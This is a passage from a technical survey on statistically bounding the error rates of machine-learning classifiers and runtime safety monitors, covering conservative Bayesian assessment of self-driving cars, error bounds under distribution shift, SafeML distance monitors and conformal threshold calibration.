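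The scores of the benign samples did not follow a bell curve either, and the fitted error rate of 3.0% was well below the observed 4.5%. Günther and Liggesmeyer call the method unreliable in such cases. Even with perfect bell curves, the bound is not strictly guaranteed, because one step replaces an average with an observed value. In their simulations, however, the bound was almost never too low.

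### Adding a few prior beliefs

An assessor often has evidence about a system beyond its test results. For example, the developers may have followed a strict process, or similar systems may have a good record. Bayesian inference can take this evidence into account. The assessor chooses a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible error rate before the test, and then updates it with the results.

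Nobody can justify a complete prior distribution. An assessor may have good grounds for being 90% confident that a failure rate meets the design goal, but not for dividing that 90% among all the rates below the goal. Analysts usually complete the distribution with a mathematically convenient curve, whose shape can determine the result when the test contains few or no failures.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a complete prior distribution. The method then uses the test results to update every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs, and reports the lowest resulting confidence. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference as the stated beliefs come closer to a complete prior.

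Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, the design goal, and wants to show that it is at most $b$, a less demanding limit. The test contains $n$ trials and no failures. In the least favourable prior, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, with a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, because a better system would have made the clean test more likely. A system that misses the goal has a rate just above $b$, since among the unacceptable systems this one is most likely to pass. The lowest justified confidence that the rate is at most $b$ is then

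$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A well-known study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well. The answer was 275 million miles, which is the rule of 3 again: 3 divided by the human rate. Zhao and colleagues assume a manufacturer whose goal is a rate 100 times lower than the human one. Setting the formula above to 95% and solving for $n$ gives the following distances:

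| Confidence before road testing that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The 10% and 90% rows are their published examples, and the other two rows come from the same formula. A cautious assessor who thought the car had a 50% chance of meeting its goal would require something close to RAND's figure.

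The last row shows how much depends on the prior belief. The method is conservative about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it accepts the stated 90% without question, which reduces the driving required by 206 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could be based on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and does not use machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. They also show that clean miles alone can never justify a bound below the design goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below the goal the rate might be.

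The test distances are manageable for machines with less strict reliability requirements. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of inspection vehicles on offshore rigs. With 90% prior confidence that a vehicle meets its design goal of one failure per 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to show that it fails at most once per 1,000 miles. The classical method requires about 3,000 failure-free miles.

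A fatality during the test changes the least favourable prior. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one fatal event in $10^{15}$ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. After one fatality, the least favourable prior puts every car that meets the goal at this floor. A fatality would be almost impossible at that rate, so observing one is strong evidence against the goal. Showing a rate of 4.12 per billion miles then takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely. Much of this difference depends on the floor, which is one of the most influential assumptions in the calculation after a failure. If the floor were one fatal event in $10^{12}$ miles, the formula would require about 2.2 billion miles.

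New software versions raise a similar problem. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor's strong belief in the design goal applied to the old version. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse.

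Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing a least favourable prior for a different question. The prior above gives the lowest confidence in a limit $b$ by placing bad cars just above that limit. Finding the highest plausible average fatality rate requires considering much worse cars, so the same prior would give too low an answer.

### Tests that are not independent

All of these calculations treat each test as a fresh trial. In practice, 300 successive camera frames may show only a dozen signs, and a classifier that misreads one frame will probably misread the next. To study this, Salako and Zhao use a model with two quantities, the error rate $p$ and the probability $\lambda$ that an error is followed by another error. The chance of a clean test is

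$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

If the tests are independent, $\lambda$ equals $p$ and the formula reduces to $(1-p)^n$. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean frames is then about 5%. If errors instead come in runs of 10 on average, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the chance rises to 73%. Nearly 3,000 clean frames are then needed to support the same claim as 300 independent ones.

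An assessor seldom knows $\lambda$. Salako and Zhao therefore combine the model with conservative Bayesian inference and let the assessor state the probability that the tests are correlated. With a 5% probability that failures cluster, confidence in the bound first rises with the number of clean tests, much as it would for independent tests, but then peaks and falls towards zero as more clean tests follow.

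This happens because the assessor has not excluded the extreme possibility that the tests are perfectly correlated, so that every result repeats the first one. A system with a failure rate just above one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. A good system with a small failure rate, whose tests are not perfectly correlated, would eventually fail. As a run without failures grows very long, the assessor should therefore find the good system less likely, because the run remains just as probable under perfect correlation.

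A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider a system with a design goal of one failure in 100,000 that passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound is 0.000047. If the assessor allows a 0.35% probability that failures cluster, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

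Perfect correlation between test results can represent ordinary faults in the test itself, even though nobody believes that a classifier which reads its first sign correctly will read all the others correctly too. Salako and Zhao mention tests in which every case is too easy, and checking software that fails to notice errors. More tests of the same kind will not expose either fault, so the assessor has to look for them directly, for instance by having someone else label a sample of the cases. A few early failures can help, since they show that the tests can produce failures. After that, a long run without failures can again bring confidence close to 100%. Confidence also holds up if the system might be completely free of faults, which Salako and Zhao consider possible for a simple reactor protection system but not for driving software based on machine learning.

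### Records that leave out the kind of failure

A safety monitor is itself a classifier, and engineers may want to use operating records to bound its error rate. Those records may show that the monitor failed on a certain date but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine how much this missing detail affects a bound on the two kinds of failure together.

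If there have been no failures, it does not matter at all, and the required number of clean decisions is the same either way. The difference appears after the first failure. In their example, a monitor in a self-driving car makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. They calculate how many further correct decisions would restore the assessor's 95% confidence:

| What the assessor knows and assumes | Further correct decisions needed |
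|---|---|
| Kind of failure unknown | about 10 billion |
| Kind known, each kind has a small minimum rate | about 10 trillion |
| Kind known, only the total has a minimum rate | no number is enough |

The numbers are far beyond any real test because the example uses an extremely strict target. Surprisingly, the assessor with the least information gets the most favourable answer, even though all three use a method designed to be conservative.

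To explain the last row, suppose the mistake was a missed hazard. The assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that every monitor that meets the target makes only false alarms. On that assumption, one miss proves that this monitor does not meet the target. An assessor who does not know what kind of failure occurred cannot draw this conclusion, and so keeps more confidence than the full record would justify. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible division of the failures into false alarms and misses, and to use the lowest.

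Labelling the kind of failure that occurred can be difficult. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, engineers cannot tell from the record whether braking was necessary. They have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on how the simulation represents other drivers. Salako and Muhammad assume that these labels are correct.

Disengagement records are even less suitable. Zhao and colleagues point out that test drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes overlook a dangerous situation that happens to end well. Drivers may also become less attentive as the car improves. Counting each disengagement as a failure would therefore introduce errors in both directions, and we could not tell whether the resulting bound was too high or too low.

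### Are the bounds too loose to use?

Engineers may object that a bound of 1.05% is little help when the classifier got only 0.5% wrong, and that requiring hundreds of millions of clean miles is no help at all. A similar problem arises in drug regulation, where official guidance recommends using the rule of 3 to assign a frequency to a side effect first found after a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, paradoxically, this can make a side effect nobody saw in the trials appear more common than it is.

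The usual reply is that a loose bound reflects missing evidence. For the exact binomial bound this is correct, and for clean tests one can prove it. Suppose someone invented a method that reported a 95% bound of 0.8% after 300 clean tests. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.9% has a 6.6% chance of a clean test, and each time the reported bound would be too low. The method would break its own promise. Only more tests or more assumptions can bring the figure down, and more tests do so fairly quickly. With the observed error rate held at 0.5%, the bounds develop as follows:

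| Tests | Errors | Exact binomial bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.05% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.63% | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.54% | 0.9% |

The reply does not justify the last column. At 1,000 tests, the difference between 1.05% and 4.4% is not due to missing evidence, because both bounds use the same data and have the same confidence level. The reply also does not fully justify the billions of extra miles after a single fatality, which depend partly on an arbitrary floor. An engineer who gets a loose bound should first check whether a better formula or a better-founded assumption would tighten it.

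The drug example has a different fault, because the guidance uses an upper limit on how common the side effect is as if it were a best guess.

Where evidence really is missing, the effort needed to collect it varies widely. For the rare traffic sign with 20 correct readings and a bound of 14%, twelve more correct readings, each of a different sign, would bring the bound below the alarm threshold of 9.1%. For a fatality rate near one in 100 million miles, only a very large fleet can collect the evidence by driving, and its software must hardly change in the meantime. Otherwise most of the evidence must come from elsewhere, such as a verified subsystem that can stop the car.

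## How can error be bounded after the data have changed?

If a carmaker tests its traffic-sign classifier in Germany and then sells the car in Portugal, the test images are no longer a random sample of the images the classifier receives in use, and the error bound from the German test no longer applies. The carmaker can get a new bound by labelling a random sample of Portuguese images and counting the errors again. If it has the images but no labels, it needs an assumption about how the new data relate to the old, and the bound is reliable only to the extent that the assumption is.

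### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Suppose that in the old data every stop sign is a red octagon and every other sign is a blue circle. A classifier that uses only colour makes no errors. In a new country, the signs are red circles and blue octagons. If colour determines the meaning there, the classifier is still always right, but if shape does, it is always wrong. The photographs are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them without labels would not show which case holds. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) uses a similar geometric example to show that labelled old data and unlabelled new data are generally not enough to find a classifier that works on the new data.

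*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves the corresponding result for measuring accuracy. One can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data only if the data and the assumptions together determine how likely each label is for each new input, so no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that more unlabelled inputs make it possible to estimate the distribution of inputs more precisely, but do not show which of the possible labellings produced the data.

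A common assumption is covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the right label for any given input stays the same. The earlier classifier, which errs more at night, was tested on images of which 80% show daylight. For a car that encounters half its signs at night, an engineer can count each night image 2.5 times and each day image 0.625 times. This corrects the measured error rate from 2% to 3.5% without any new labels.

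Reweighting works only if the old data include enough examples of every kind found in the new data. If 1% of the old images showed night, each of them would count 50 times, and the result of a test with 10,000 images would depend mostly on 100 of them. If none showed night, there would be no night images to reweight. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) also points out that no statistical test can verify covariate shift.

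### Why classical bounds reach 100%

An older approach adds a penalty for the distance between the old and new data. Its best-known result, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007, has the form

$$\text{new error} \le \text{old error} + \text{sampling term} + d + \lambda$$

The divergence $d$ depends on how much the share of inputs that satisfy a yes-or-no rule differs between the old and new data. It is twice the largest such difference among all the rules that the chosen type of model can express. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on old and new data that a single classifier of that type can achieve.

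Suppose the old images show mostly daylight and the new ones mostly night. The rule "the image is dark" holds for 5% of the old images and 95% of the new ones, so $d$ is at least 1.8 and the bound is at least 180%. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the engineer learns nothing from this bound. It would be just as high if the classifier read every sign in the dark images correctly, because $d$ depends on how well some rule can separate the two sets of images, even if that rule has nothing to do with traffic signs. Neural networks are flexible enough to separate most pairs of data sets.

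Computing $\lambda$ requires labels for the new data, so users of the bound have to assume that $\lambda$ is small. The sampling term grows with the flexibility of the model, and for a modern network it can exceed 100% by itself.

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 bounds of this general kind and found that 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without new labels. None of the original papers had computed its full bound for a neural network. Breitholtz and Johansson then calculated four bounds for two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and classifying X-ray images. All four bounds were above 100%, even though the data were arranged so that covariate shift held and the old data overlapped with the new.

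Much of the looseness came from the sampling terms. In the four bounds Breitholtz and Johansson calculated, these terms depend on how far training moves the network's weights from a starting point that must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. They reduced the terms by using part of the training data to choose a better starting point and the rest to compute the bound. Some of the bounds then became informative, and the tightest they could compute from the available data used reweighting.

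An engineer with a finished classifier can avoid most of this problem. The classical bounds have to hold for every classifier that training might have produced, but the engineer needs a bound for only one, and can measure its error on the old data directly with held-out cases. The engineer then only has to bound how much worse that classifier could do on the new data.

### Training a second classifier to disagree

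Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, limit this by training a second classifier, which they call a critic. The critic learns to agree with the first classifier on the old data and to disagree with it on the new data. For a classifier $h$ and a critic $g$, the disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h,g) = \text{disagreement on new data} - \text{disagreement on old data}$$

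A classifier's error is its disagreement with the true labels. If $y^*$ stands for the true labelling, the new error is therefore exactly the old error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody knows $y^*$ on the new data, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the critic. They assume that $\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,g)$, or in words, that the critic's gap is at least as large as the gap for the true labels. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

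$$\text{new error} \le \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{old}} + \hat{\Delta}(h,g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}} + 4n_{\text{new}})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}}$$

The first two terms are the old error and the critic's gap, both measured on held-out cases. The last term allows for sampling error and comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

Suppose a sign reader gets 2% of 5,000 old images wrong, and the engineer also has 5,000 unlabelled new images. The critic disagrees with the sign reader on 3% of the old images and 15% of the new ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. At 99% confidence the sampling term is 4.8 points, so the bound is 2 + 12 + 4.8 = 18.8%. The bound assumes that the critic's gap is at least as large as the rise in true error. If the true error on the new images is 10%, it has risen by 8 points and the bound is valid, but if it is 25%, it has risen by 23 points and the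 bound is too low.

The assumption is plausible because nobody chose the true labels to make this classifier fail, whereas the critic is trained for that purpose. But the critic must have the right amount of freedom. A critic that could compute any function would disagree with the classifier on every new image it could distinguish from the old ones, and the bound would return to 100%. A critic that is too simple may find a smaller gap than the real one. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which can only take weighted sums of numbers that the classifier has already computed. These numbers are either the classifier's features (the values in its last internal layer) or its logits (the raw scores for each category). There are fewer logits than features, so they give the critic less freedom.

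Rosenfeld and Garg note that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so the theorem does not derive the bound from a weaker assumption. It replaces a direct guess about the error with an easier question, which is whether a simple rule that fits the old data could make the classifier look worse than it is. Anyone who later obtains labels can check the answer. Among shifts with at least 500 new images, the researchers could establish with near certainty that the assumption held in 55.7% of cases for features and 25.7% for logits. The data did not prove it false in the remaining cases.

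### A bound compared with best guesses

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 collections of images and compared it with four error estimates that also use unlabelled data. The shifts included tumour slides from new hospitals, satellite photographs from later years, and drawings in place of photographs.

The simplest method subtracts the network's average confidence on the new data from 100%, so an average confidence of 90% gives an estimated error of 10%. Difference of confidences adds any fall in average confidence to the old error. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold so that the share of old cases with confidence below it equals the old error rate. The share of new cases below that threshold is the estimated error. For example, if a classifier gets 5% of old images wrong, ATC sets the threshold so that 5% of all old images fall below it. If 12% of new images fall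 below the same threshold, the estimated error is 12%. Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures how much probability would have to be moved to turn the network's outputs on the new data into the labels of the old data.

The following results are for training methods that are not domain-adversarial, a term explained below. The bounds have a nominal confidence of 99%, and the errors are in percentage points.

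| Method | Mean absolute error | Coverage | Average shortfall when too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% | 12.2 |
| COT | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| Disagreement bound, features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Disagreement bound, logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Logits, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |

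An unbiased estimate of error would be too low about half the time, but ATC's was too low 70% of the time. The estimates were furthest off where the classifier did worst, which is a serious defect in a safety monitor because that is when the system most needs a fallback. This probably happens because networks often stay confident on unfamiliar images, so their confidence falls less than their accuracy.

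The disagreement bound, by contrast, was almost never too low, so its mean absolute error is practically the same as its average overstatement. If a classifier gets 10% of the new images wrong, the bound would typically be about 25% with logits and about 38% with features. If the designer has decided to switch the function off at 20%, either bound would make the system fall back unnecessarily.

One could instead add a safety margin to the most accurate estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this by choosing a margin that gave the desired coverage on all but one of the image collections, then applying it to the one left out. With a target of 95%, ATC reached 94.4% coverage and the same mean error as the logit bound, 15.0 points. But when ATC's adjusted estimate was too low, it was off by 8.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the bound. The bound's sampling term accounts for chance variation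 in the choice of images, which more images would reduce, whereas a margin learned from other shifts fails when the new shift is unlike them, and more images of the new shift do not help.

The bound depends heavily on the number of new images. Some of the shifts had as few as 68 test images, and with that few, the sampling term alone adds at least 18 points to the bound.

### When training hides the shift

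Domain-adversarial training is meant to make a classifier work on new data. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict from the classifier's features whether an image is old or new. The classifier is penalised whenever the discriminator is right, so the features of old and new images gradually become alike.

This undermines the disagreement bound, because any critic with a large gap can also be used to distinguish old images from new ones. Suppose a critic disagrees with the classifier on 3% of old images and 43% of new ones. The rule "call an image new if they disagree" is then right for 97% of the old images and 43% of the new ones, or 70% on average. In general, a gap of $\Delta$ gives an accuracy of $(1+\Delta)/2$. Training that keeps the accuracy of every such rule close to 50% therefore keeps the critic's gap close to zero, even if the classifier is no better on the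 new images. For example, the network might give snow-covered stop signs the same features as clear yield signs. It would then misclassify the stop signs, and a critic using those features could not distinguish them from the yield signs.

For classifiers trained in this way, coverage of the logit bound fell from 98.9% to 75.0%, and the bounds that failed were too low by 5.3 points on average. The feature version still covered every case, while ATC's coverage fell to 18.3%. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted the logit bound's failure from the form of their assumption. An engineer can therefore rule out that bound for such a classifier in advance. This is harder with estimates like ATC, because nobody has stated as clearly when they work.

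### Two revisions of the critic

Later researchers changed the critic's training in opposite directions. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) consider the critic too conservative where the old and new data overlap. If some new images look just like old ones, the training rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing on the same kind of image, so it may disagree more than it needs to. They train another classifier to tell old images from new, and reduce the reward for disagreement on new images that look old. The resulting bounds were tighter on several data sets and still reliable.

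The bound requires an extra assumption that, where the old and new data overlap, the classifier's errors contribute no more to the new error rate than to the old one. This could fail if, for example, both data sets contain rainy examples, the classifier often errs on them, and they make up more of the new data.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found that the original critic may not be conservative enough. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, which require a smooth measure of success. A count of disagreements is not smooth, so Rosenfeld and Garg trained their critic with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Marchant and colleagues proved that with more than two categories, the critic that does best on this surrogate can fall short of the largest possible gap, even with unlimited data.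 An understated gap lowers the bound, which may then fall below the true error.

The problem arises for images that are somewhat more common in the new data than in the old. Suppose one type makes up 6% of old images and 10% of new ones. A critic that disagrees on all images of this type adds 4 points to its gap. But with 43 categories of traffic sign, the original loss favours agreement on any type whose old share is between about 51% and 100% of its new share. Here the ratio is 60%, so a perfectly trained critic would agree on this type and leave the 4 points out of the bound.

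The repair is a new loss for the new images, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic gives to the first classifier's answer. Marchant and colleagues also present a proof that the best critic under this loss always has the largest possible gap, but they appear to have overlooked a case. For the type of image above, the loss is lowest when $p$ is 6/16, or 37.5%, however the critic divides the other 62.5%. If the critic spreads that 62.5% evenly over the other 42 categories, its top choice is still the first classifier's answer, so it agrees with the first classifier where it should disagree. The new loss allows the right critic, which the old one excluded for this type of image, but does not guarantee it.

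The new loss produced the largest gap in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and training method. Under domain-adversarial training, it reduced the number of bounds that were too low from 13 to 6. With either loss, though, the bounds failed more often than their guarantee allowed when the allowed failure rate was small.

The improvement also makes the bounds looser. In a further experiment, Marchant and colleagues trained new classifiers and computed both bounds once for each shift. Since training is partly random, they warn against reading much into single rows, but the results give an idea of the size of the bounds:

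| New data | True error | Bound, original loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, colours saturated | 8.8% | 15.4% | 37.6% |
| Small photographs, pixelated | 32.0% | 47.9% | 76.9% |
| Satellite images from later years | 47.1% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| Familiar categories, new subtypes | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| Clip art in place of product photographs | 61.9% | 100% | 100% |

In the fourth row, the new loss gave a bound that was too low, while the old loss gave a valid bound. Over all 17 shifts in this experiment, the bound reached 100% seven times with the new loss and three times with the old.

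Both versions of the bound fail under deliberate tampering. Marchant and colleagues made small changes to half of the images in one test set, chosen to raise the classifier's error without raising the critic's gap. The true error rose from 9.3% to 35.7%, but the bound stayed at about 28.5% with the new loss and about 20% with the old one. The argument that nobody chose the new data to make the classifier fail does not apply to such an attack.

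A modest number of labels would often be more useful than a better critic. The true error on the pixelated photographs is 32%, so an engineer who labelled 50 of them at random would find about 16 errors, giving an exact binomial bound of about 49% at 99% confidence. This is close to the original critic's bound and far below the new critic's, and it requires no assumption about either critic. With 300 labels, the bound would be about 39%. The disagreement method is most useful where labels take weeks to obtain, as with some medical images, or where the system has to act before anyone can look at the data.

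### Measuring distance without bounding error

SafeML, a family of monitors that researchers at the University of Hull and elsewhere introduced in 2020, also compares old and new data without labels, but it reports only a distance between them, not a bound on the error. *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, describes the version for traffic signs. The car collects a batch of images and groups them by the class the classifier assigned. For each class, it compares the distribution of pixel values in the batch with that in the training images.

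The difference can be measured in several ways. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If 30% of training pixels but 55% of new pixels are darker than a certain level, and no other level gives a larger gap, the distance is 0.25. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values of one distribution would have to move to match the other. Aslansefat and colleagues also resample the data 1,000 times to check that a measured distance is unlikely to be due to chance.

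The system then accepts the classifier's answers if the batch is close to the training data, collects more images if it is borderline, and asks the driver if it is very different. Aslansefat and colleagues leave the batch size and thresholds to safety experts. They acknowledge that the approach may be unusable when the driver has little time to decide.

A distance of 0.25 does not correspond to any particular error rate. A new camera might brighten every image without changing the classifier's accuracy, while a small sticker on a sign might barely alter the pixel statistics but make the classifier misread the sign. The case for SafeML is that accuracy tended to fall as distance rose in the data sets its developers tried. The classical bounds turn a distance between data sets into a guarantee, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful. SafeML avoids that problem by offering no guarantee,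 so the designer has to find a threshold by experiment.

### How many images, and how far is too far?

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, proposed a systematic way to choose the batch size and the threshold. They tried it in a driving simulator with a classifier that distinguishes three driving styles. In the "dangerous" style, the driver exceeds the speed limit by 30%, ignores all traffic signs and keeps no distance from other cars.

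They chose the batch size with power analysis, which calculates how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. The most demanding of the three styles required 91 samples. They multiplied this by a safety factor of 1.3 and settled on 120, or four seconds at 30 frames per second. Successive frames are not independent, however, so 120 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent samples. Power analysis also shows only whether a test can detect a difference, not whether the difference harms the classifier.

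The threshold started at the distance between the training data and the test cases that the classifier got wrong. It was then raised in steps of 0.1 standard deviations, and the numbers of good and bad batches that set off an alarm were recorded at each step. A batch counted as good if the classifier was right 80% of the time, and as bad only if it was wrong every time. This extreme definition was chosen to keep false alarms down, but it makes the monitor's task much easier than in practice, where a classifier that is right 30% of the time also needs an alarm.

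With the moderate driver, they found a workable threshold for every distance measure except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. The monitor performed worst with the dangerous driver, where a misjudgement would matter most. They describe the ratio of true to false alarms in that case as "exceptionally worse", and repeating the experiment in two other simulated towns gave similar results.

The method looked better on real photographs of German traffic signs, where a threshold completely separated right answers from wrong ones. But the classifier was 99.73% accurate and had made too few errors to study, so Farhad and colleagues removed one type of sign from its training data. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, and most of the errors then involved the removed type. Such errors are probably easier to detect than confusion between two types of sign that were in the training data.

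### Corrections and later uses

A year later, several of the same researchers revised the method in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023). They replaced the power analysis with a resampling method that does not assume a bell curve, which raised the batch size in the simulator from 120 to 140. They also replaced the fixed threshold with a score between 0 and 1, so an operator can accept less uncertainty near a school than on an empty road. To calibrate the score, they mixed clean and corrupted images in varying proportions, recorded the distance and the share of wrong answers in each batch, and fitted a curve to the results.

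They compared the new score with the 2022 thresholds on traffic signs obscured by artificial fog and frost. A batch counted as bad if the classifier got fewer than about 60% of its images right.

| Distance measure | 2022 threshold: alarms (false) | 2022 threshold: misses | 2023 score: alarms (false) | 2023 score: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér-von Mises | 0 (0) | 104 | 125 (16) | 23 |
| Anderson-Darling | 61 (53) | 102 | 133 (19) | 21 |
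| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 89 (72) | 97 | 139 (16) | 15 |
| Wasserstein | 517 (353) | 0 | 129 (20) | 27 |

The old thresholds missed nearly all the bad batches with three of the measures. With the fourth they missed none, but 68% of the alarms were false. Even after retuning for the new images, they missed at least 100 bad batches with every measure. The comparison is only approximate, because the implied number of bad batches varies from 104 to 164 within the table. It also favours the new score, which the researchers had calibrated on the same kinds of corruption, whereas the old thresholds came from a test that left out a category.

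They also tested it on blurred images, a corruption absent from the calibration set, using a different cut-off for the score. With the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, 5 of 13 alarms were false on blurred images, compared with none of 11 on fog and frost. The numbers are small, but they fit the rule that a method tuned on one kind of shift may not work as well on another. Like ATC, the score is an error estimate and not a bound.

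Engineers have applied SafeML to network intrusion detection, robotics and drone inspection of wind turbine blades. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends the approach to quantum machine learning, still describes threshold tuning as a challenge.

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, connected SafeML to a simulated platoon, a line of automated cars that follow a human driver. If an image of a speed limit sign differs too much from the training images, SafeML raises an alarm, which is combined with speed, distance and sensor quality in a larger calculation. In one case, the car's speed and distance were acceptable, but the alarm raised the probability of the state that calls for a fallback from 4% to 54%, and the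 car switched to a simpler form of cruise control.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues report eight alarms in detail, two of which were false because the classifier had classified the sign correctly. They consider these false alarms harmless because the fallback does not disrupt driving. However, they had mostly selected images that the classifier got wrong, so the share of false alarms on an ordinary road could be far higher. Their monitor also compares a single photograph with a pool of many. One photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than the pool, so the test may flag many images that the classifier can classify easily.

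## How is the alarm threshold set?

The cost-ratio rule gives a threshold directly, but only if the monitor produces a trustworthy probability. Most monitors produce a score with no fixed meaning, such as a distance or the disagreement between several networks, so the designer has to find the threshold from labelled examples. The designer usually sets the threshold to hold one of the two error rates at a chosen level. The other error rate then depends on how well the score separates safe outputs from unsafe ones.

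### Which error to fix

The simplest procedure is to run the monitor on cases that the classifier got right and set the threshold so that a fixed share of them, say 5%, score above it and are rejected. Weiss and Tonella chose their traffic sign thresholds this way. The procedure requires no examples of failure, but it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

A designer who also has examples of failures can treat the 5% as a limit on false alarms and choose the monitor that misses the fewest failures within that limit. With a single score, this gives the same threshold, because a lower one would exceed the limit and a higher one would only add misses. The examples of failures become useful when the designer can choose between several scores or combine them. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor with two scores, one for what the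 robot observes and one for its planned actions. One variant caught every failure but raised false alarms very often. The version that required both scores to be high caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms.

Developers can instead set the threshold to give a fixed miss rate and accept the false alarm rate that results. This requires examples of unsafe outputs, which are rarer than safe ones and can be expensive to collect.

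| Procedure | Cases needed | Error it controls | Error it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a fixed share of known-good cases | Safe | False alarms | Misses |
| Fix a false-alarm budget, then minimise misses | Safe, and some unsafe | False alarms | Misses, but as few as the available scores allow |
| Fix a miss rate | Unsafe | Misses | False alarms |
| Maximise the F1 score | Both | Neither | Both |

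The F1 score in the last row is a common measure that balances misses against false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) computes a threshold for its monitor based on the F1 score. It also computes one that guarantees a detection rate, on the grounds that a miss is often worse than a false alarm.

### Conformal calibration, step by step

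A threshold that puts 5% of the calibration cases on the wrong side will put only roughly 5% of new cases there, and with few calibration cases the difference can be large. Conformal calibration corrects for this. To limit misses to 5%, the designer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect cases with unsafe outputs that played no part in training the classifier or the monitor. Suppose there are 99.
2. Compute the monitor's score for each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
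3. Add one to the number of cases, multiply by the target and round down. Here, 100 × 5% = 5.
4. Use the score at that position, the fifth-lowest, as the threshold, and raise an alarm at or above it.

The proof requires one assumption, called exchangeability: if a new unsafe case joins the 99 old ones, every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to have the lowest score, the second-lowest, and so on up to the highest. The monitor misses it only if its score is below the fifth-lowest of the old ones, which means that it must be among the lowest five of all 100. The probability of that is 5 in 100. Ties can only reduce it, because the monitor also raises an alarm at the threshold itself. In general, with $n$ unsafe cases and the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold,

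$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{n+1}$$

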